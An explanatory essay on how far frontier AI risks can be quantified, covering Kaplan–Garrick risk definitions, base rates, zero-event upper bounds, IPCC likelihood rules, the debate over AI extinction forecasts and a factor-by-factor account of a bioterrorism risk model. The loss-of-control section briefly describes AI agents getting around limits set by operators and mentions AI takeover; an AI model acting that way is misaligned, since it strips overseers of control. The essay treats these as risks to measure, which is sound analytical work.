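# Which Frontier AI Risks Can Be Quantified

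## What it means to put a number on an AI risk

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A single system can draft a contract, write software, explain a laboratory procedure and work for hours on a company's computers with little supervision, and some of these abilities could do harm on a large scale. Quantifying such a harm means estimating numerically how probable it is over a stated period, how large it would be, or both. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, contrasts this with qualitative assessment, which generally describes a risk in words, such as "small" or bigger than some other risk. Developers want numbers to help them decide whether to release a model, regulators to decide whether to let that decision stand, and insurers to set a premium that would cover the losses.

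"Risk" has more than one official definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes unexpected gains. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The paper gives the safety standard priority for frontier AI because lives are at stake. The EU's AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

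### Scenario, likelihood, consequence

The safety meaning has a precise form, and it came out of nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each thing that can happen gets one line in a list, and the list is the risk:

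R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Here s is a scenario, p is its probability, and x measures the damage. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying the two can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value.

A hypothetical hospital group shows why people multiply frequency by cost anyway, and what goes wrong when they do. Suppose that ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) disrupts one of the group's sites about once every five years, costing €500,000 each time, and that an attack shutting every site would happen once in a thousand years and cost €100 million.

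One site disrupted: 0.2 per year × €500,000 = €100,000 per year
Every site shut: 0.001 per year × €100,000,000 = €100,000 per year

The total, €200,000 a year, is the expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over outcomes. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, gives euros per year as the unit for risks of this kind. An insurer could base a premium on the total, but it doesn't show that the group can absorb a disrupted site, whereas a total shutdown might put it out of business. The evidence for the two probabilities also differs greatly. The 0.2 is a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in the past, per year or per opportunity. The group can find it in its own records and those of its neighbours. No hospital records cover a thousand years, so the 0.001 must have come from another source.

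Questions about AI usually concern marginal risk, which is the difference between two such totals, one with AI and one without. Suppose that AI tools raise the rate of single-site disruptions from 0.2 to 0.26 a year, and the rate of total shutdowns from 0.001 to 0.003. The extra disruptions add €30,000 a year and the extra shutdowns €200,000. Almost nine-tenths of the marginal risk then depends on a change in the shutdown rate that is too small for any hospital's records to reveal. Nobody can go back and observe the baseline either, because it is a world without AI.

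For reasons like these, Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to describe risk. They preferred a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much damage. They considered a family of curves better still, because it would let an analyst claim, for example, 90% confidence that damage of a certain size occurs at no more than a certain rate.

Their definition relies on a list of scenarios that never ends, and the worst one may be missing. Critics of a 1975 study of reactor accidents had already raised this problem. Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category for the missing scenarios and gave it a probability like the rest, using as evidence the fact that none of them has happened yet. This puts a number on a vague worry, but the category also needs a consequence, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the damage from an accident that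 nobody has described.

### Frequency and degree of belief

People had argued for some 200 years about whether probability means a frequency (the share of trials in which something happens over a long run) or a degree of belief (how confident a person is, given what they know). Kaplan and Garrick thought both camps were right about different things. To make degrees of belief precise, they imagined a lottery basket with coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Everyone is equally confident that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or less, and Kaplan and Garrick called that confidence "probability 0.632". Giving a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow then means having the same confidence in its winning as in drawing one of those coupons, even though the horse will run that race only once.

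A past frequency is easier to check than a probability given to a single future event. If a commuter's train ran late on 18 of the last 90 working days, anyone with the log can recount, and anyone who doubts that the rate will hold can count again over the next 90. But if the commuter gives the train company a 5% chance of going bankrupt this year, neither outcome will prove the 5% wrong. A checker would need many of her forecasts to see whether the things she rates at 5% happen about one time in twenty.

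Aven (2010) uses frequencies when similar situations can recur and subjective probabilities when the situation is unique. A first catastrophe from an AI system would be unique, so its probability would be subjective.

Most practical estimates mix the two. Kaplan and Garrick's example is a turbine trip, an unplanned shutdown of the turbine at a power plant. An engineer who wants its yearly rate has general knowledge of the machine, the record of this plant, and the records of similar turbines elsewhere. Bayes' theorem combines them:

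p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

The engineer starts with a probability for each possible rate φ, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence E if φ were the true rate, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This also works when the evidence is that nothing has happened. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the chance of none in T years is e^(−φT). If the hospital group has gone ten years without a total shutdown, the chance of this is 90% at a true rate of once a century and 99% at once a millennium, so the record does little to distinguish the two rates. With fifty similar groups and 500 years without a shutdown between them, the chances become 0.7% and 61%, and once a century starts to look very unlikely.

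Pooling of this kind works only if the fifty groups are alike and the coming years resemble the past ones. AI makes both conditions harder to meet, because the tools and their uses keep changing while the records accumulate.

Kaplan and Garrick answered the complaint that there isn't enough data to use probability by saying that in such a case "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". The logic is hard to fault, but it only justifies writing a number down, and whether to trust that number is a separate question. They also held that two rational people with identical evidence must reach identical figures, which is an ideal rather than a description of how specialists behave. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that catastrophic AI risk often involves disputes over how the scenarios fit together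 as well as what values to put into them.

When data are scarce, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. Typically they ask several experts for a range on each step of a scenario, test them on questions with known answers, and combine the ranges. The result is still a degree of belief, however many experts contribute. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend testing experts this way and stating the uncertainty openly.

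### Three families of risk

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system for it, such as a criminal who has a model write the code for a break-in. It leaves the most familiar kinds of evidence, such as victims, police files and insurance claims. An analyst can begin with the base rate of such attacks before AI, then estimate how many people or groups would attempt a given attack (the actor count) and measure how much AI improves someone's ability to do a task (uplift). Evidence is plentiful for ransomware attacks, which are frequent enough to fill databases, and far scarcer for biological attacks.

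In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily regain it. There are no attackers to count and no past catastrophes to study. The available evidence consists of laboratory tests and precursor events, which are lesser events that would have to happen on the way to a catastrophe. One candidate is an AI agent getting around the limits its operators set. Such events can be counted, but converting the count into a probability of catastrophe also requires the share of precursors that would lead to one, and there is no record from which to estimate that share.

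Structural risk is harm that builds up through many ordinary uses of AI and the reactions to them, rather than through a single attack or failure. Lost jobs and declining trust in the news are common examples. Data may be plentiful, since governments publish employment figures and pollsters already ask about trust. But other causes also affect these figures, and without a single event, it is hard to say what a probability would refer to. It makes more sense to ask how much of a change is due to AI. Jackson and colleagues cover only misuse and parts of loss of control, leaving out labour displacement, although they think some of their questions about method may carry over.

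### Who asks for numbers, and what they accept

Sixteen AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published safety frameworks that describe when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model typically needs them once it reaches a capability threshold, which describes what the model can do. For example, a threshold might be that a model can guide a beginner through producing a known pathogen. This threshold doesn't specify how many beginners would try, how many the police would stop, or how many people would fall ill.

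Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it poses. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone sails on it, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Touzet and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They treat capabilities as sources of risk and capability scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of likelihood and harm. They surveyed what was public in 2025, including material from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that attempts to estimate risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. In the companies' defence, they can test a capability in a laboratory before release, but they cannot measure the number of would-be attackers or the state of a country's defences there.

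The European Union goes further, at least on paper. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety part concerns models with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model, according to a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

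Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as of August 2026, signatories' duties closely match the three questions of 1981. They develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the pathways that could lead to it, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. However, the estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so one company could describe a risk in words while its competitor gives figures. The listed examples include a single score such as "moderate", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

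Companies have similar latitude in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the current model has not reached, but adding risk estimates to the definitions is optional. They must also take their risk analysis into account and leave a safety margin. The only forecast their frameworks must contain is when the company expects to have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. That forecast can be a probability distribution, but it does not estimate harm.

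Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This standard doesn't prescribe a particular technique. Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and note that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, and the Seoul commitments also leave the details of method largely undefined. The effects are already visible in biology. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, providers' evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

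These gaps have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and independent evaluation. In July 2026, the Office and the signatories also discussed "marginal-risk clauses" in company frameworks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, reports that the Office will allow companies to invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. A company that relies on one therefore needs a defensible estimate of a difference in risk, which is often harder to get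 than an estimate of either total.

### Where specialists disagree

Jackson and colleagues want quantitative methods for AI but doubt that the ones used in nuclear or aerospace engineering will transfer directly. These methods assume that engineers can specify in advance, at least broadly, how a system may fail. But general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors can look like correct answers.

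Touzet and colleagues are more optimistic about quantification, but they accept that only some risks are suited to it and that others need qualitative or semi-quantitative substitutes. Their example of a semi-quantitative method is the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. They also examined five other industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against outcomes that industry considers unacceptable.

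An older tradition doesn't use probabilities. Under the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, certain dangers are intolerable, and states can accept the prohibition without first agreeing on the odds. There is a trace of this approach in the preamble to the EU Code, in which signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the scientific data.

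The dispute is partly about what a number is for. Ransomware attacks on hospitals have happened before, and someone could at least try to count the attackers. An AI takeover has no past cases and no attackers to count. Kaplan and Garrick would assign a probability to both, with a much wider spread of curves for the takeover. A sceptic would answer that a spread from negligible to near certain gives a regulator nothing to act on, and that a single figure from the middle would mislead. The question is which frontier AI risks resemble the ransomware attack, which resemble the takeover, and what evidence could move a risk from one group to the other.

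## Tests a risk must pass before its probability can be estimated

An assessor can use six questions to decide whether a risk's probability is worth estimating. They are listed in the order the assessor would answer them, because an event must be defined before its occurrences can be counted. A risk may do well on some questions and badly on others, and the pattern determines what kind of number, if any, the assessor can defend.

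### The six tests

The assessor first needs a definition clear enough to settle whether the event has happened. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's SB 53 concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and investigators could usually establish whether an incident had crossed either line. Some threshold definitions instead refer to "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which fails this test because two evaluators could look at the same result and disagree about whether it counts. Forecasters can make a vague event precise, but the assessor should check that the precise event is still the one people worry about. On the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance of human–machine intelligence parity before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.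 Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak for the forecast to mean much for policy.

The probability must also have a source, either a base rate, if enough similar events have happened, or a mechanism that someone has checked against observation. Car insurers have records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing one set of records over another might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Asteroid researchers have no global catastrophes to count, but they have physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Deaths caused by AI so far provide neither a base rate nor a tested mechanism. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few of these deaths to show a trend,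 and that any trend would describe current technology, while people are worried about future systems.

A rate also needs a denominator, so the assessor must be able to count actors or opportunities. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, and airlines know how many hours they fly. For misuse, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each makes in a year. AI could raise both, by drawing in new attackers and by letting existing ones work faster. Loss of control does not yet pass this test, because nobody has settled what counts as an opportunity. It might be a conversation, an hour of an agent's work or a newly trained model, and a one-in-a-million chance per opportunity would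 mean a very different level of risk in each case.

Past data are a guide to the future only if they come from a stable mechanism, a causal process that will keep working as it did when the data were gathered. Liver damage from medicines comes close to meeting this condition. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) observes that doctors already know what it looks like and what it costs, so they only need to find out how often a given drug and dose cause it. Human livers don't adapt in response to a trial, whereas cyber attackers and defenders adapt to each other from month to month. Most current risk models represent only one attack path against one assumed defence. The AI systems themselves also change, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing them to modelling a control system that could rewrite its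 own logic while running. A mechanism may be stable enough to support an estimate for the next three months but not for the next ten years, so the estimate should state what would make it expire. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues held generally wanted events, such as the release of a much more capable model, to trigger revisions, rather than the calendar alone.

Most catastrophes require several steps, and the assessor has to know whether success at one makes success at the next more likely. In a power grid, engineers can draw the generators, lines and transformers, see which ones back each other up, and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues note that neural networks do not come apart into components like this. The same difficulty arises with an attacker who uses one AI model throughout an attack. Take a hypothetical attack with four steps, each of which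 succeeds 30% of the time. If the steps are unrelated, the whole attack succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8%

Now suppose that half of the attackers have a strong AI model and succeed at each step 55% of the time, while the other half succeed 5% of the time. The average at each step is still 30%, but the chance of completing the attack is more than five times as high:

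0.5 × 0.55⁴ + 0.5 × 0.05⁴ = 4.6%

Most attackers who get past the first step have the strong model, so their chance of passing the second is 51%. Experts can avoid the error by estimating each step on the condition that the earlier ones succeeded, if they know enough. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, which is "rarely justified", since a model that helps to write malware probably also helps to hide it. Checking every pair of inputs soon becomes laborious, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. This is one reason modellers disagree about whether to build detailed models or estimate outcomes directly.

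Finally, someone must be able to find out that the estimate was wrong while it is still useful to know. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records. Murray and colleagues say a cyber model can easily be reviewed if it predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures barely change. A 1% forecast of human extinction by 2100 fails this test because survival would not refute it, and nobody would be left to check it after extinction. In intermediate cases, an assessor may be able to check part of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's assumptions with experiments that measure uplift among novice hackers. Agreement would support the assumed success rates, though it wouldn't show how many novices intend to attack anyone.

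### What kind of number the answers allow

Few risks from frontier AI pass all six tests, but a failure often leaves a weaker statement that the assessor can still defend.

| What the assessor can state | What it requires | Hypothetical or actual example |
|---|---|---|
| Annual frequency | A pass on all six tests | Ransomware disrupts one of a hospital group's sites about once in five years |
| Change relative to a baseline | A defined event and a fair comparison with and without AI | AI raises the success rate of attacks by half |
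| Upper bound | A defined event, a count of years or trials without one, and a stable process | At most 3.7% a year after 80 years without an event |
| Severity only | A scenario specific enough for someone to work out the damage | Insured losses from a specified car bomb |
| No number | A written account of what is known and unknown | A harm that nobody can yet describe or measure |

A change relative to a baseline can be easier to defend than a frequency because unknown quantities may cancel out. If annual losses equal actors × attempts × success rate × damage, and AI raises only the success rate, from 2% to 3%, losses rise by half whether there are 50 actors or 5,000. The number of actors no longer cancels out if AI changes it too. If AI also doubled the number of actors, losses would triple. The comparison is also getting harder to make, because records of attacks without AI will become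 scarce as attackers adopt it in ways that investigators can't see. Jackson and colleagues expect that experiments with recruited participants may become the only way to supply the baseline.

When frequency data are missing but assessors can still do some reasoning about likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise probabilities. A band such as "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year" shows how uncertain the assessor is, but the assessor still needs evidence to justify both ends.

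An assessor can estimate a risk's severity without estimating its likelihood. In its 2024 data call, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the wind and the weight of the explosive, and the losses covered property, interrupted business and injured workers. An insurer can calculate these from its list of policies without judging how likely the attack is. For some harms, even severity is hard to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human-rights harms as examples that are hard to capture in clear estimates, including qualitative ones.

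### What zero events can show

A record without a single event still supports an upper bound. Assume again, as for the hospital group's shutdowns, that events arrive independently at a constant rate. If p is the annual probability, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the bound at 95% confidence, look for the value of p at which a clean record this long would have had only a 5% chance:

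(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For eighty years, the exact formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7%. If the true annual probability were higher than that, the chance of eighty years without the event would be less than one in twenty.

Eighty years without the event can't lower the cap on its annual probability below 3.7%. An event with that probability has a 31% chance of happening within a decade, so the record is of little use to a regulator who needs to rule out such odds. Lowering the cap to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without the event. The true probability may well be far below the cap, but showing this would require other evidence.

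The bound also depends on which years the assessor counts. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as an exception to the general lack of data for checking risk models, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit. That limit applies to a world in which attackers had little or no help from AI. If only the last three years resemble the future, the exact formula gives a cap of 63% a year (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few years and would give 100%). An assessor who applies the eighty-year cap to a world with frontier AI is assuming that AI has not changed the risk, which is usually the point in dispute.

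### How climate scientists decide

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, restricts when its authors may state a likelihood. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, where scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, authors describe only how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. With better knowledge they can give the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range. Authors give the likelihood of an event only at the fifth level and a full probability distribution only at the sixth, and at both levels their confidence in the finding should be "high" or "very high".

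Confidence and likelihood are separate scales. Confidence is a verbal judgement of the evidence and of agreement among experts. Likelihood is a probability expressed in fixed terms, where "likely" means at least 66% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the panel's methods, describes both scales as still in use. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An assessor who has no idea whether an AI takeover will happen would break this rule by writing 50%, because that is a claim about the odds and the assessor has no basis for making one.

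Under the guidance, authors should also consider rating causes and effects separately when one finding depends on another. They can be very sure what would follow from an event but quite unsure whether it will occur, just as an insurer can estimate the losses from the Atlanta bomb without forecasting whether it will go off. Rules like these don't guarantee a good result. Participants at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues liked the idea of a similar body for AI, but noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure. They also noted that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections.

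### The case against numbers for AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by induction, deduction or subjective judgement. Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans or lose control of it. Deduction needs a theory from which the probability can be calculated. Physics provides much of that theory for asteroid impacts, but AI risk depends on technical progress and political decisions, and models of these rest on much shakier assumptions. A forecaster who relies on subjective judgement can offer only a track record in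 its support.

A forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of how well they estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probabilities. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike and about a hundred thousand might be enough, which is still more than anyone is likely to answer. Someone with an excellent record on elections could therefore overstate the risk of extinction ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing. Subjective estimates do vary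 widely, and in one months-long tournament the high end of the AI experts' range was at least 100 times the low end of the specialist forecasters'.

Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using such forecasts, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones, because these come up often enough to test a forecaster. They object to a government using such forecasts to restrict people's freedom, because it owes those people a justification and a guess can't provide one. They leave underestimates aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a reasonable position on political legitimacy, but an insurer or a company's safety team can't ignore underestimates, which could bankrupt the insurer or lead the company to release a dangerous model.

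Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, are also dissatisfied with the evidence, though they believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, but they speak only for themselves. They argue that nobody can list all the ways a frontier system might cause a catastrophe, so nobody can guard against each one. Google DeepMind, for example, derives its capability thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Yet a model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or is very good at planning and delegating. Evaluators who test only for knowledge of biology could miss a model with one of the other abilities.

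Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because they add up only the scenarios that someone thought to include. Such a total could show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this would reduce the number of disasters that nobody has imagined, but it wouldn't show how many remain.

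### What explicit numbers are good for

Collman and colleagues nevertheless want AI companies to publish estimates of the total risk they are creating and of how much they are willing to accept, even if the figures are guesses. Others could then criticise them. Murray and colleagues similarly argue against words such as "significantly", because claims that use them are hard to prove wrong. The companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), says that specific numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

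Murray and colleagues ran a small test of whether an expert can spot a wrong probability. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reader can catch a bad number when the reasoning comes with it. But one reviewer in one field is weak evidence, and cybersecurity experts have plenty of cases to compare a figure with.

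*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, shows, partly by accident, that numerical estimates can expose contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. The reply imagines someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Those figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

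The best real example in reply to the objection about track records is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% by 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, published commentary swung between warnings and flat denials. This is good evidence that a crowd can usefully estimate the probability of an event with few close precedents. But the event was well defined, new information arrived daily, and the question was settled within eleven weeks. Extinction from AI has none of these features, so the Ukrainian case doesn't answer the objection.

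Both sides can be right, because exposing an assumption takes much weaker evidence than setting a limit on risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rank two safeguards in the same order. A company can use that ranking to decide where to spend its security budget, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how large the remaining risk is, or at least an upper limit on it.

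## Biological attacks: estimates built on few past cases, expert forecasts and a laboratory trial

AI developers test their models on biology because a model that can guide a beginner through laboratory work might also help a terrorist. In principle, an analyst can estimate this risk like other kinds of misuse, starting from the number of malicious actors. But terrorists have seldom used biological agents, and none is known to have started a large epidemic.

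### What past attacks can support

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. According to *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19, only 38 of them involved biological weapons. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, attributes nine deaths to such attacks over the same years, five of them from the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001.

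Other counts differ because they use different definitions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats, and reports several estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 123 biological events between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. These counts support a rough base rate of between one small incident every three years and four a year, usually with few or no casualties.

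That base rate is little help with epidemics, because nobody knows what share of small incidents could have become one. For large attacks the count is zero. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants and notes that there is no suspected case of a biological weapon killing 100,000 people. The zero-event bound explained earlier turns the fifty years from 1970 to 2019 into a cap at 95% confidence:

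1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8% a year

Published estimates are far below the cap. Righetti puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, about 39 times below the cap. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gave 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic, about 19 times below it. The record can't show which published figure is right, so any estimate below the cap depends on judgement. The chance of fifty years without an epidemic would be 93% if the true probability were 0.15% a year and 60% if it were 1%, which is Righetti's estimate for a world with much more helpful AI.

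Some of the 2022 forecasters expected the future to differ from the past. The biorisk specialists' median forecast was two attacks by non-state groups killing at least 1,000 people by 2050. That is about 7% a year, above the cap for an event that also has no precedent. At most 14 specialists contributed to this forecast, and their median for attacks killing 100,000 was zero. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 0.038 such attacks by 2050, or roughly 0.14% a year. This is close to Righetti's baseline, but partly by luck, because Righetti counts smaller epidemics and only lone attackers.

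### Righetti's six factors

Righetti wrote the report for GovAI, a research organisation, to estimate how much more likely an epidemic would become if a trial showed that AI helps more people make a virus. Capability tests don't answer that question. The scenario covers only attacks in which one person or a very small group makes and releases a virus that kills at least 10,000 people. Attacks by states and better-funded groups need separate models.

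The model divides potential attackers into three groups and multiplies six factors. In the table, an arrow shows how a value changes in the main AI scenario.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
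| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Some values vary slightly from one part of Righetti's report to another. These come mostly from its detailed tables, and multiplying them by hand reproduces the baseline:

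PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million = 0.585% a year
Graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million = 0.156% a year
Others: 200 million × 0.05% × 26% × 0.01 per million = 0.026% a year
Total: 0.767% × 20% = 0.15% a year

PhDs are by far the smallest group, yet they account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk.

The number of people is the best-supported factor. Righetti started from US degree statistics, adjusted them for wealth and scaled them up to the world.

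Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. An earlier panel of 12 experts put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. The 2025 survey implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs, and Righetti settled on 1% and 20%. Righetti assumes that the number of people still trying roughly halves each time the required effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. But in the survey, 63% of the graduates' expected successes came from people who kept going for at least a year. To raise the overall rate much, AI would have to help the majority who give up after a few months.

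To estimate an attacker's chance of overcoming practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police, Righetti looked at success rates for several kinds of crime. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, 10 succeeded. Two of 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War injured their target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. These rates range from 6% to 78%. Righetti then raised the estimate because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than average. This is a sensible way to account for dependence between the steps, although the size of the adjustment is a guess. The report's text gives the adjusted figure as 50%, but its detailed table uses 26%. Its summary tables also label this row as the share of attackers who would be caught or stopped, but the numbers in it are success rates.

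The share of people who would try is the weakest factor. Righetti estimated it partly by looking for past attackers who might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to. A researcher's database suggested about two with science degrees in some thirty years, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Righetti also used publicly listed plots against US presidents as a comparison, which occur about eight times as often. The final range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. Because the model multiplies its factors, an error of that size in every group would change the result by the same factor. Public records may also miss most attempts. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States intend to use one particular toxin, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Security agencies may have better data, but outsiders can't check it.

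Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic from three judgements: a 40% chance that a known design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick it, and an 80% chance that it would then spread. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%. The evidence comes largely from private conversations, and the survey's respondents split into two groups on whether a known design could cause an epidemic. The last factor, the number of deaths, is easier to estimate because there are data on natural epidemics, although a few very large ones account for most of the average.

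### What the AI scenario adds

The main AI scenario is based on two hypothetical test results. In a three-month randomised trial, AI raises the share of graduates who can make the virus from 1% to 11%. In a second test, AI helps graduates write attack plans that judges from the national security community rate as satisfactory. Only the first result directly changes a factor in the model. Righetti keeps the graduates' practical success rate at 26%, assuming that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who get through the laboratory stage.

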